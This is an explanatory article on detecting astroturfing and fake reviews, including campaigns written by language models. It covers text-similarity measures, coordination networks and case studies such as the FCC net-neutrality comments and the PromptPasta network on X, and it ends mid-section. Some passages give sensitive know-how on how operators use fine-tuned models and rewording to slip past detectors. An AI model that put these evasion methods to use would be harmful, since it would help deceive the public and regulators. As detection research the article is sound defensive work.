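# Detecting astroturfing written by language models

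## What astroturfing is and what language models change

Astroturfing is the faking of popular opinion by a person, firm or state that arranges posts to look like the independent views of many people. The word plays on "grassroots", a term for movements that ordinary people start themselves, and on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, trace it to Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas who in 1985 received many letters against a plan to raise taxes on alcohol and dismissed them as "generated mail". Alloing and colleagues do not vouch for the story. They also leave open whether the alcohol lobby wrote and posted the letters itself or drafted them for willing citizens to sign. Any definition of astroturfing has difficulty with real people who sign someone else's words.

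A commercial example is a kettle maker who pays one writer to post fifty glowing reviews under fifty names. In a political example from South Korea, secret service agents posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter to influence the 2012 national elections. Both kinds continue. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million comments on the Facebook and Instagram accounts of European public broadcasters. It found political campaigns, bot-driven hate speech and commercial spam, with more coordinated activity around Iran than around any other topic. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used false-front journalists and a think tank; the Iranian one also posted comments in bulk.

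### Three overlapping terms

Scholars disagree about how broadly to define astroturfing. Alloing and colleagues reviewed 41 articles on the subject and found narrow definitions, which contrast it with grassroots action, and broad ones, which include click farms and trolling. Some authors limit online astroturfing to political actors, but Alloing and colleagues think this is too restrictive because fake commercial comments work in much the same way. They define astroturfing by concealment, so a group that poses as a private individual is astroturfing even if its message is genuine, while a politician who spreads disinformation under their own name is not.

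A fake review is one that does not report a genuine experience of the product or service, whoever or whatever wrote it. This is close to the legal test in Britain, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the consumer regulator, explains in *Fake reviews* (2025). A review does not become fake because the seller disagrees with it, a friend paid for the item, or a hotel guest left early after feeling unsafe. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) covers reviews by people who do not exist, reviews by people who never used the product, and reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience. The FTC adds that the last kind concerns the experience and not the opinion, so a buyer who sincerely loves a bad kettle has written a genuine review. If a customer reports a real experience but hides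 that they were paid to write it, the British guidance classes the review separately as a "concealed incentivised review", which is also illegal.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Meta's term, now widely used, for groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. *Inauthentic Behavior*, Meta's policy for Facebook and Instagram, defines the general offence as deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same individual or individuals. The coordinated kind is a "particularly sophisticated" version, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An older wording in the change log also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta has since dropped that condition, so a purely commercial network could apparently now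 qualify. Meta enforces the policy regardless of content or ideology.

*Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) recounts how researchers have adapted the term to their own uses. It warns that detection methods have trouble telling manipulation from legitimate activism, and that mistakes can silence activists. Activists also coordinate, but a campaign, meaning the set of accounts and posts that one operator uses for one purpose, only appears to be the work of separate people.

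### A false crowd with honest-looking opinions

Suppose three hundred accounts object to a new road because it will destroy an old wood. The road will destroy the wood, and many real residents object to it for that reason, so a fact-checker who checks each post separately finds nothing to correct. Together, however, the posts falsely imply that three hundred people reached this view independently.

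Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, distinguish astroturfing from disinformation because the sentiment in a post need not be false, and the deception lies in the fake crowd. They conclude that traditional methods for detecting disinformation do not work against astroturfing. Fake reviews differ slightly, because each contains the false claim that the writer used the product. But a remark that a kettle's handle gets hot may still be true, and only purchase records or knowledge of the writer could show that the writer never owned the kettle.

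The number of voices matters because readers take it as evidence. According to several studies that Alloing and colleagues review, an impression of consensus makes people more willing to join a cause or trust a brand. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns. However, she treats the campaigns' effect on public opinion as an open question.

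### From hired writers to a language model

Until recently, faking a crowd of supporters online meant paying people to write the posts, and even a diligent writer cost money for every new post. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) analyses this arrangement as a principal–agent problem, in which one party pays another to act for it and cannot see how hard the other is trying. The hired agents do not share the operator's goals, so they shirk. The easiest way to fill a quota is to paste the same message into several accounts, and the operator can prevent this only with close and expensive supervision.

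The copying could be detected. Schoch and colleagues examined 33 Twitter campaigns, each with at least 50,000 tweets, and looked for pairs of accounts that posted or reposted the same message within a minute of each other. On average, this simple test caught 74 per cent of a campaign's accounts. The agents also tended to tweet during office hours and go quiet on days off in the country they targeted.

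An operator has no reason to copy posts when a language model, an AI system that generates text, can write new ones. Dawkins and colleagues took the role of a reasonably sophisticated attacker and used language models to produce 505,159 posts on eleven contested topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. In one procedure, they gave a model a single human tweet and asked for ten different tweets with the same meaning. In another, they had a model summarise the topic and stance of a real tweet, then asked for a casual post based only on that summary. They consider the second procedure much closer to how a real operator would work.

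The ordinary versions of the models wrote tweets that were too long and had too many emojis. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, removed most of these habits. Dawkins and colleagues used no more than 2,000 real tweets for it and spent between 3 cents and $26 per model. They then asked 250 people to sort tweets into human and AI-generated. On posts from the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the participants were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

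A prompt can also set the language and persona, so a model can write the same message as a complaint from a retired nurse in Leeds or, in French, as a joke from a student in Lyon. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US presidential election, tweeted mainly in English, Russian and German, and needed people who could write those languages. Personas were also a weak point for such organisations, because agents often put little effort into making them convincing.

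Even when a language model writes the posts, someone still has to open the accounts and direct them at the same target. Schoch and colleagues argue that coordination is inherent in any information campaign and therefore hard to hide. Their test now supports this only in part. Its search for simultaneous reposts does not depend on wording, but its search for simultaneous original posts requires identical text, which an operator with a language model does not need to produce.

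### Two separate questions

Proving that AI wrote a text does not prove that the text is part of a hidden campaign, or vice versa.

| | A person wrote the text | AI wrote or reworked the text |
|---|---|---|
| **A genuine, independent opinion** | A hotel guest describes a bad night in their own words | A genuine customer has an AI tool polish a clumsy review before posting it |
| **Part of a hidden campaign** | A paid writer invents fifty reviews under fifty names | A seller buys software-generated reviews that look like the work of individual customers |

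Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, observes that most existing work examines how far a single message is AI-generated and does not consider coordinated activity. But even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would make mistakes if used to detect astroturfing. It would flag a real customer who polished a review with a language model and miss a paid writer who wrote a fake review without one.

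Review sites disagree about whether customers may use AI to help write reviews. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, Amazon and Trustpilot said they would allow AI-assisted reviews that reflect a genuine experience, while Yelp's guidelines require reviewers to write their own copy.

American regulators have reversed themselves on a similar point. In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool to generate reviews, on the theory that such a tool had little or no legitimate use. The agency withdrew the ban in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites a White House instruction to remove burdens on AI, but it also argues that a customer may properly use the tool to write a first draft and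 then edit it. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, which is suspicious because of the number per user, not because software wrote them. The FTC now points out that its original complaint never alleged that anyone had published them.

It is still useful to ask whether AI wrote a text. Dawkins and colleagues regard AI origin as an important signal of inauthenticity, and they are surely right where few ordinary users write with AI. The signal weakens as more honest people write with it.

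### How to measure a detector

A detector is any procedure that scores how suspicious a post, an account or a group of accounts is. It computes the score from a signal, which is a measurable trait, and flags the item if the score reaches a threshold. In the method of Schoch and colleagues, one signal is that two accounts repost the same message within a minute of each other. The score is the number of times the pair has done so, and the threshold is ten. The one-minute window acts as a second threshold. A longer window catches more campaign accounts, but one that is too long also catches ordinary users, and Schoch and colleagues suggest keeping it below eight hours, the length of a working day.

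To see how well a detector works, imagine that a site tries one on 1,000 reviews and knows that 100 of them are fake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of fake reviews that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of genuine reviews that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are fake, here 80 of 125, or 64 per cent. So although the detector flags only 5 per cent of genuine reviews, more than a third of the reviews it flags are genuine. Precision falls as fakes become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

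Schoch and colleagues report a recall above 80 per cent and a false positive rate of about 1 per cent for the Internet Research Agency's American campaign. These are good figures, but the test used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, and a platform is likely to face a far lower proportion of fakes.

AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, so it doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two genuine reviews score 0.7 and 0.2, the fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it gives weight to thresholds that no platform would tolerate. A detector can have a high AUC and still catch few fakes at the very low false positive rate that a site with millions of honest users needs.

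### Why ground truth is scarce

All of these figures require ground truth, meaning certain knowledge of which items are fake, and operators do not volunteer it. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) say in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* that without ground truth, such as the verified identity of the agents, researchers can hardly judge a campaign's scope or effectiveness.

Researchers usually test detectors against lists of accounts that a platform has already removed. Schoch and colleagues used lists that Twitter published from 2018 onwards, but they acknowledge that Twitter might have found the accounts with techniques similar to theirs. If so, a detector that looks for simultaneous posting would score well because the listed accounts were chosen for posting simultaneously, and campaigns that avoided doing so would be missing from the list. Twitter kept its methods secret, but Schoch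 and colleagues found some reassurance in the Iranian data. Twitter released those accounts in batches several months apart, even though accounts in different batches had posted the same messages together. If Twitter had used their method, it would presumably have caught those accounts at the same time.

The South Korean case is stronger evidence because Twitter did not identify the accounts. Investigators took the account names from the laptops of secret service agents, a rare kind of seizure, and the names later appeared in court documents.

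Choosing genuine accounts for comparison is also difficult. If researchers choose ordinary users who look nothing like the campaign accounts, almost any detector will succeed. Schoch and colleagues criticise an earlier study for comparing campaign accounts with members of the US Congress, British parliamentarians and academics, whom no astroturfer was imitating. Schoch and colleagues instead chose users from the targeted country who were using the same hashtags in the same debates, and matched them to the campaign accounts by level of activity. Even a sample like this may contain undiscovered campaign accounts.

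Other researchers avoid the problem by making the fakes themselves. Dawkins and colleagues generated their machine-written posts and took their human tweets from before March 2022 to exclude AI text. Grimme placed messages written by a GPT model into real streams of posts. These labels are about as certain as labels can be, but the campaigns are the researchers' guesses at what an operator would do.

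## Finding copied and reworded text

Schoch and colleagues searched for identical posts. Looser methods of comparison can match posts that have been reworded more heavily, but they also match more posts by people who have no connection to each other.

### Identical text and shared phrases

The strictest method looks for exact matches. A program first normalises each text by removing trivial differences such as capital letters, punctuation and double spaces. It then computes a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others. Finding copies only requires sorting the codes and looking for repeats, so the program can handle tens of millions of texts with little computation. But changing a single word produces a completely different code, so this method misses reworded copies.

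A more forgiving method compares short sequences of words. Take two reviews of a kettle:

- This kettle boils fast and looks great on my counter.
- This kettle boils quickly and looks great on my counter.

Each review has ten words and therefore eight overlapping three-word sequences, starting with "this kettle boils". The changed word falls in three of the eight, so the reviews share the other five. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together:

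J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 5 / (8 + 8 − 5) = 5/11 ≈ 0.45

The scale runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (the same set of sequences). The two kettle sentences score only 0.45, despite differing by one word, because short texts contain few sequences and one changed word affects a large share of them. The same edit in the middle of a 200-word review would leave J at 0.97. Comparing single words instead would raise the kettle pair's score to 9/11, or 0.82, but it would also raise the scores of unrelated reviews, since many kettle reviews contain the words "kettle" and "great".

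Jindal and Liu (2008) used this measure in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, one of the first studies of fake reviews. They compared 5.8 million Amazon reviews by two-word sequences and treated a pair as duplicates if J was at least 0.9. They set aside duplicates posted by one person about one product, since that person might have clicked the button twice. They counted the rest as spam, such as the same text under different names or on different products. Using these duplicates as ground truth, they trained a classifier on other traits of the review, the reviewer and the product, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. This approach was reasonable in 2008, but a detector trained this way learns to recognize fakers who were careless enough to reuse text.

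### Searching millions of texts

Comparing every pair of texts becomes impractical as a collection grows. For example, 22 million texts make about 242 trillion pairs. MinHash, a standard shortcut, finds pairs that are likely to be similar without comparing them all.

1. The program gives every word sequence a number that behaves as if it were random, and keeps only the smallest number in each text. Among all the sequences in two texts, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two texts end up with the same minimum only if that sequence is one they share, so the chance of agreement is exactly J.
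2. It repeats this with, say, 100 different numberings. Each text now has a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures agree is an estimate of J.
3. It cuts the signature into b bands of r numbers each. If two texts agree on every number in at least one band, the program compares them in full. It never looks at the other pairs.

The chance that two texts agree on a whole band is J^r, so the chance that they fail to agree on any of the b bands is (1 − J^r)^b. A pair therefore goes forward with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b. With 20 bands of 5 numbers, this gives:

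| Similarity of the pair (J) | Chance that the program compares it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.45 (the kettle reviews) | 32% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

These settings suit long texts with light edits, and they would miss the kettle pair two times out of three. Cutting the same 100 numbers into 50 bands of 2 makes the kettle pair almost certain to go forward, but so do 87 per cent of the pairs at J = 0.2, most of which are probably unrelated.

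### Weighing words and comparing meaning

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) ignores word order and weights each word in a text by its importance. The weight is the number of times the word occurs in the text multiplied by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If 900 of 1,000 kettle reviews include "kettle", the logarithm is about 0.1, so the word gets little weight. If ten include "limescale", the logarithm for that word is about 4.6.

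Each text becomes a list of such weights, one for every word in the vocabulary. The program compares two lists by cosine similarity: it multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lists' vector lengths. Two texts with no words in common score 0, and two with the same words in the same proportions score 1. If all words weighed the same, the kettle pair would score 0.9. If "fast" and "quickly" each weighed twice as much as the other words, it would score 9/13, or 0.69. Shuffling a text's sentences does not change its score, so an operator cannot avoid detection that way.

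Now suppose that a language model rewrites the first review completely:

- Hot water within a minute, plus it suits the kitchen.

This version makes the same two points but shares no words with the original, so their Jaccard and TF-IDF similarities are both zero. A model can produce hundreds of such versions.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A model trained on large amounts of text gives passages with similar meanings similar lists, and the program compares the lists with the same cosine formula. The rewritten review now scores high against the original, but how high depends on the embedding model, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another.

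| Method | One word changed | Fully reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no match | no match |
| Jaccard, three-word sequences | 0.45 | 0 |
| Cosine of word lists, equal weights | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cosine of embeddings | very high | high |

Embeddings often capture a text's topic better than the writer's stance, so "the lid leaks" and "the lid never leaks" can have similar embeddings.

### The net-neutrality docket

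The largest public trial of these methods came before language models were in wide use. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them for faster delivery. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that American agencies must consider public comments when they write rules. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on this proposal.

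Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) studied 21.7 million comments for the Pew Research Center in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*. They treated comments as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.95, and by that rule only 6 per cent were unique. Seven texts made up 38 per cent of all comments. The FCC received 86,237 comments in one second, at 7:18:04 p.m. on May 24. No two were identical, but most opened with some variation on a voter telling the FCC they were worried about internet regulation.

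In a 2017 analysis on HackerNoon, Jeff Kao first hashed the 22 million comments to find exact copies, which left 2,955,182 distinct texts. Kao did not normalise the comments beforehand, because stray characters might show how someone had submitted them. Kao then represented each text by the average of its word embeddings and grouped texts whose averages were close together. Fewer than 800,000 comments remained outside any group.

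The largest group in favour of repeal held 1.3 million comments, and hardly any of them repeated another word for word. Lining them up showed that they all followed the same sentences, with synonyms swapped in at each slot, as in a mail merge. A template with only a few slots can produce many versions. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) counts 1,440 from a template with six slots and two to five choices in each.

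The New York Attorney General's office spent years investigating the companies behind the comments and found the proof of fraud that similar text had not provided. In 2021 it concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, 2021). According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, a campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for more than 8.5 million. One advertising firm claimed to have persuaded over 1.5 million people to put their names to comments, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database that appeared online in 2016 and reused most of the others from an earlier FCC proceeding. Three other companies, responsible for 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. The office found no evidence that the broadband companies themselves had direct knowledge of the fraud.

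A further 7.7 million comments apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. That student, however, wanted to keep the rules.

Text matching alone would also have flagged many honest people's comments as fraudulent. The most common comment, with 2.8 million copies, was a form letter in favour of net neutrality from the campaign website battleforthenet.com. Hitlin and colleagues found 475,482 comments, nearly all of them variations on that letter, with the same timestamp to the second. They took such bursts as a sign of automation, which is probably right, but an advocacy group that uploads its collected signatures in one batch would produce the same pattern. Fight for the Future's *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) objected that the Pew study had "conflated legitimate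 grassroots advocacy" with fraud. The group was campaigning for net neutrality and had an interest in objecting, but the objection is sound. Even a comment assembled from a fill-in-the-blanks template is not necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed their true name.

Kao noticed that supporters of net neutrality more often departed from their form letter, while comments for repeal tended to be exact copies in larger blocks. This difference may help with detection, since small personal edits suggest that somebody read the letter before sending it. However, a language model could now make such edits to every copy.

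### AI-assisted letters to regulators

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted seven to five to reject rules discouraging gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board, which usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, had received tens of thousands of emails. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that more than 20,000 of them came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

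The district's staff became suspicious because of the volume of messages alone, not because anyone had compared the texts. Its cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Reporters later obtained the records through public records requests. The consultant who ran the campaign had already taken credit for it, including in a sponsored article.

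Despite the headline, it isn't clear what AI did in this campaign. CiviClick advertises "message assistance" for writing custom letters in place of repetitive form letters, but the company did not answer the reporters' questions. Its chief executive said elsewhere that staff had contacted more than half a million people from a database of advocates. If so, some of the letters may express the senders' real opinions in words they didn't write, which would be consistent with two people confirming their messages. Three denials out of five responses are alarming, but five responses are far too few to estimate the share of false letters, and the district drew no firm conclusion. The campaign's effect on the vote is also uncertain, because a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances and many opponents spoke at the meeting in person.

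*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (Takemura) describes how advocates for the rules pressed for an investigation. CleanTechnica (2026) reported in March 2026 that California lawmakers had taken the request to the state's attorney general. A similar dispute arose around San Francisco, where the air district was considering its own rule on gas water heaters. According to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid a software company that uses AI, and the company sent at least 85 of the letters against the rule. The district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

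Campaigns also still use copied text. In October 2026 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, published a review of 17,419 comments on an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) reports that about 60 per cent of them contained the same letter in favour. These came from some 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment each. That pattern would fit a genuine letter-writing drive, but most of the senders listed out-of-state phone numbers, and some residents said that the campaign had used their names without permission.

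About 4,700 other comments, mostly against the permit, came from 17 internet addresses. A search for copied letters would have flagged the supporters' comments but could easily have missed these. Torrez did not allege that anyone had used AI, and wrote that the review "does not establish who is responsible for any particular comment".

### PromptPasta

"Copypasta" is internet slang for a block of text that people paste again and again. In *PromptPasta* (2025), Alethea, a company that sells tools for detecting influence campaigns, uses the title term for the version in which a language model rewrites the message for each post. Alethea found at least 400 accounts on X that did this. They mostly praised members of the second Trump administration, and X suspended at least 70 of them during the investigation.

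The network averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account, so no account posted suspiciously often. It posted only replies to other people's posts, often within 5 to 15 minutes. The wording varied, but some adjectives recurred. Posts praising the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, frequently called her both "honest" and "transparent". Alethea's software could match identical posts easily, but the small variations made it harder to trace the whole network.

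The operator gave the network away in other places:

- Most of the accounts had been opened in batches on the same dates, and no major event explained the surges.
- Some accounts shared a profile picture, and many used photographs taken from real users or stock sites.
- Activity fell mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, with very little at weekends. The hired agents whom Schoch and colleagues studied kept office hours too.
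- Posts carried mistakes that a human editor would probably have caught, such as the hashtag #Trump2021 and wrong spellings of Leavitt's first name.
- At least one account posted what looked like a model's error message. Alethea reproduced it word for word with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The accounts also contradicted themselves and each other. One praised the television presenter Rachel Maddow and later attacked her, and a cluster of about 140 accounts split over the administration's handling of the Epstein files. Alethea takes this as a sign that the models' posts reflected the online mood instead of a script. That is plausible, but real people also change their minds about politicians.

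The evidence that one operator ran these accounts is strong because the accounts share so many unrelated traits. The evidence about the tool is weaker, and Alethea itself calls the error message inconclusive. Alethea has not identified the operator and cannot know how many accounts in the same network avoided these mistakes. Most of the mistakes were also easy to fix. If the operator had staggered the sign-ups, used fresh pictures and checked the output before posting, the remaining evidence would have been mainly the repeated adjectives and the timing of the replies.

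### Scoring a whole narrative

*Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) combines four signals, since any one can fail. It scores all the messages that one source, such as a Telegram channel, published about one event, rather than judging whether AI wrote a particular post.

- Lexical diversity (D) is the share of distinct words in a window of 500 words, averaged as the window slides through the text. Low diversity suggests a template.
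- Burstiness (B) measures whether posts come in spikes. If μ is the average gap between posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps, then B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ). Clockwork posting gives −1, random timing about 0, and extreme spikes close to +1.
- Repetition (R) is the Jaccard similarity between the source's 100 most common three-word sequences and those of every other source, averaged over the others.
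- Semantic sameness (H) is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of up to 800 of the source's messages.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis rescale each measure within each event so that the lowest source gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The synthetic narrative coordination score is then 0.25H + 0.25B + 0.25R − 0.25D.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis computed a combined score from four measures for six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities across six political events, about 353,000 messages in all. IntelSlava, a pro-Russian channel, ranked first in four of the six events. Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, had the highest semantic sameness on most events but ranked last among the Telegram channels on all six, mostly because it publishes in Russian. Russian has more word forms than English and shares no three-word sequences with English text, so Rybar looked diverse and original. Antonakaki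 and Ioannidis conclude that no single measure is enough, but the example also counts against the combined score, since two of its four parts were measuring language instead of coordination.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis had no labelled fakes, so they could not calculate precision or recall. Their main check was whether the rankings stayed stable from one event to the next, and the rankings largely did. This shows that the channels have lasting habits, but not that those habits are signs of coordination. The six events are also less independent than they suggest, because the same channels recur throughout and the one-year window on Gaza lies entirely inside a longer one.

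Because of the rescaling, each measure also has a top-scoring source even if nobody is coordinating anything. On the event about US–Ukraine diplomacy, the highest score went to wartranslated, a channel that translates reports from the Ukrainian front, largely because it posted in sharp bursts. The study covered only openly run channels and public forums, so it didn't test the score on groups of accounts posing as unrelated people. For now, the score is a way to choose what to read first. Antonakaki and Ioannidis propose setting the weights from known influence campaigns, which would properly test the score.

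### When honest people say the same thing

The Reddit community r/CredibleDefense, where members discuss military affairs, scored between 0.51 and 0.62 on semantic sameness, while the Telegram channels scored between 0.32 and 0.46 on the two main events. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the forum's scores to its narrow subject and specialist vocabulary, not to coordination. Shared phrases can also occur without coordination. While Washington and Kyiv were negotiating over minerals, "rare earth minerals" was among the common phrases of four channels, and it would have been hard to cover the talks without it.

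A sensible precaution is to set the similarity threshold from genuine posts on the same subject, so that a group is flagged only if its posts are more alike than those of ordinary people. Even then, a careful operator can stay under the threshold by basing each fake post on a real person's opinion, as in Dawkins and colleagues' summary procedure.

Coordinated rewording is harder to detect in product reviews because genuine buyers share an experience. If a new kettle has a badly fitted lid, two hundred buyers might complain in their own words within a week that steam scalds their fingers. A program that compares embeddings would find a tight cluster of new reviews with one message. It would find much the same cluster if a rival firm had paid for two hundred complaints about the lid.

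## Finding accounts that act together on social media

When the wording of two hundred complaints about a kettle lid doesn't show whether they are genuine, the behaviour of the accounts that posted them may still reveal a campaign. Real buyers may have little in common apart from the kettle, while accounts run by one operator tend to share the same links, repost the same messages or become active at the same times. Researchers look for these overlaps with a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose behaviour is more similar than chance would explain.

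### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) combined several earlier methods into one general procedure in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that genuine users act somewhat independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. The procedure doesn't need labelled examples of fake accounts.

1. Choose a trace, meaning a recorded action that two accounts can have in common, such as sharing a link, using a hashtag, reposting a message or posting in a particular minute. The choice depends on a guess about the campaign. If the operator seems to be promoting a website, shared links are the natural trace. Accounts with too few actions to judge drop out here.
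2. Count, for every pair of accounts, how many traces they share.
3. Correct the counts, because busy accounts and popular posts produce matches by chance.
4. Keep only the strongest ties. Pacheco and colleagues often kept the top 0.5 or 1 per cent.
5. Extract clusters. The simplest kind is a connected component, a set of accounts in which a path of ties joins each one to all the others.

Pacheco and colleagues also recommend reading the clusters' posts by hand. They tried the procedure on five Twitter datasets, using a different trace for each. For the Hong Kong protests, they linked accounts that posted the same pictures. Twitter gave every upload a new address, so they compared the colours in the images, which also matched copies with slightly different cropping or brightness. They found three clusters totalling 315 accounts, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

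Researchers linked accounts that posted identical sequences of five or more hashtags on the same day in the run-up to the 2018 US midterm elections. They anticipated that an operator might paraphrase messages with a language model (GPT-2 at the time), but reasoned that the paraphrases would probably keep the same hashtags in the same order to reach the same audience. The largest group on one October day had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf after gun deaths. These accounts were coordinated, but their users had presumably agreed to it.

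### Correcting for busy accounts and popular posts

Suppose that two campaign accounts have 40 posts each and 8 matches between them, while two newsrooms have 2,000 posts each and 60 matches. Raw counts rank the newsrooms first. A common correction divides the number of matches, c, by the geometric mean of the two accounts' post counts, n₁ and n₂:

w = c / √(n₁n₂)

| Pair of accounts | Posts | Matches | w |
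|---|---|---|---|
| Two campaign accounts | 40 and 40 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Two newsrooms | 2,000 and 2,000 | 60 | 0.03 |
| A small account and a newsroom | 40 and 2,000 | 8 | 0.03 |

The last pair might be a reader who shares a newspaper's stories. A fifth of the reader's posts match the newspaper's, but the tie is weak because the newspaper publishes so much. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) found this correction essential in *TeleTwin*. In their first tests, raw counts ranked large genuine news channels above the campaigns, because channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

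A shared repost is weak evidence that two accounts are acting together if many other accounts reposted the same message. TF-IDF can correct for this by treating each reposted message as a word and giving rare messages more weight than common ones. Pacheco and colleagues used this weighting on tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation targeted by disinformation during Syria's civil war. They found one group of accounts that amplified messages supporting the organisation and another that amplified messages against it.

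The cut-off for strong ties is harder to justify, because a rule that keeps the top 1 per cent will always keep some, even in a network where nobody is coordinating. As a better test, Pacheco and colleagues suggest that future work shuffle the data at random many times and measure how often chance alone produces a tie as strong as the real one. The cut-off can also change the relative sizes of political clusters. In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), lowering the similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 made the Conservative cluster grow much more than the Labour one.

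### Sharing the same links within seconds

Coordinated link sharing is a version of this method for Facebook. In *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues used it to study political news before the Italian general election of 2018 and the European election of 2019. They looked for pages, groups and verified public profiles that shared the same articles within a very short time of each other, and found several networks of them. Some members were openly political, while others presented themselves as entertainment pages but also shared political stories.

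*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind the method, which is that many pages may share the same link but are unlikely to do so repeatedly and within seconds unless they coordinate. Both conditions matter, since two pages that follow the same newspaper will occasionally post one of its stories at the same moment.

*Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) uses sharing data to set a threshold for near-simultaneous sharing. It models the gaps between successive shares of a link as a mixture of two kinds, near-simultaneous shares averaging about 10 seconds apart and ordinary shares averaging about 227 seconds apart. A gap of less than 33 seconds is more likely to be the near-simultaneous kind. Ordinary sharing would still produce gaps that short about 13 per cent of the time, so the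 paper flags only pages and groups that exceed this rate by a statistically significant margin. Of 40 shared links, about five would fall below the threshold by chance, and 15 would be very hard to explain that way.

Coordinated link sharing has proved useful for finding dubious publishers. *Coordinated Link Sharing Behavior as a Signal to Surface Sources* (Giglietto, Righetti and Marino, 2020) reports that it was associated with a higher risk of problematic news sources in three separate sets of stories. The paper proposes it as an aid to fact-checkers, which seems the right use because the association does not prove that any particular page is problematic.

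Operators also adjusted to enforcement before language models were good enough to help them. *Adapting to Mitigation Efforts* (Giglietto, Terenzi and colleagues, 2020) followed a link-sharing network through 2020. From March, the network increasingly put its links in the first comment under a clickbait photo or status instead of in the post. Later it also mixed in stories from respected newspapers such as La Repubblica. The newer *CooRTweet*, free software from the University of Urbino, applies the same logic to any shared object, including clusters of similar images, and can combine several platforms.

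### The choice of time window

Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies together within a 30-minute window, far longer than the 33-second window used on Facebook. They counted only accounts with at least eight posts, since any two users might happen to post in the same half hour once or twice.

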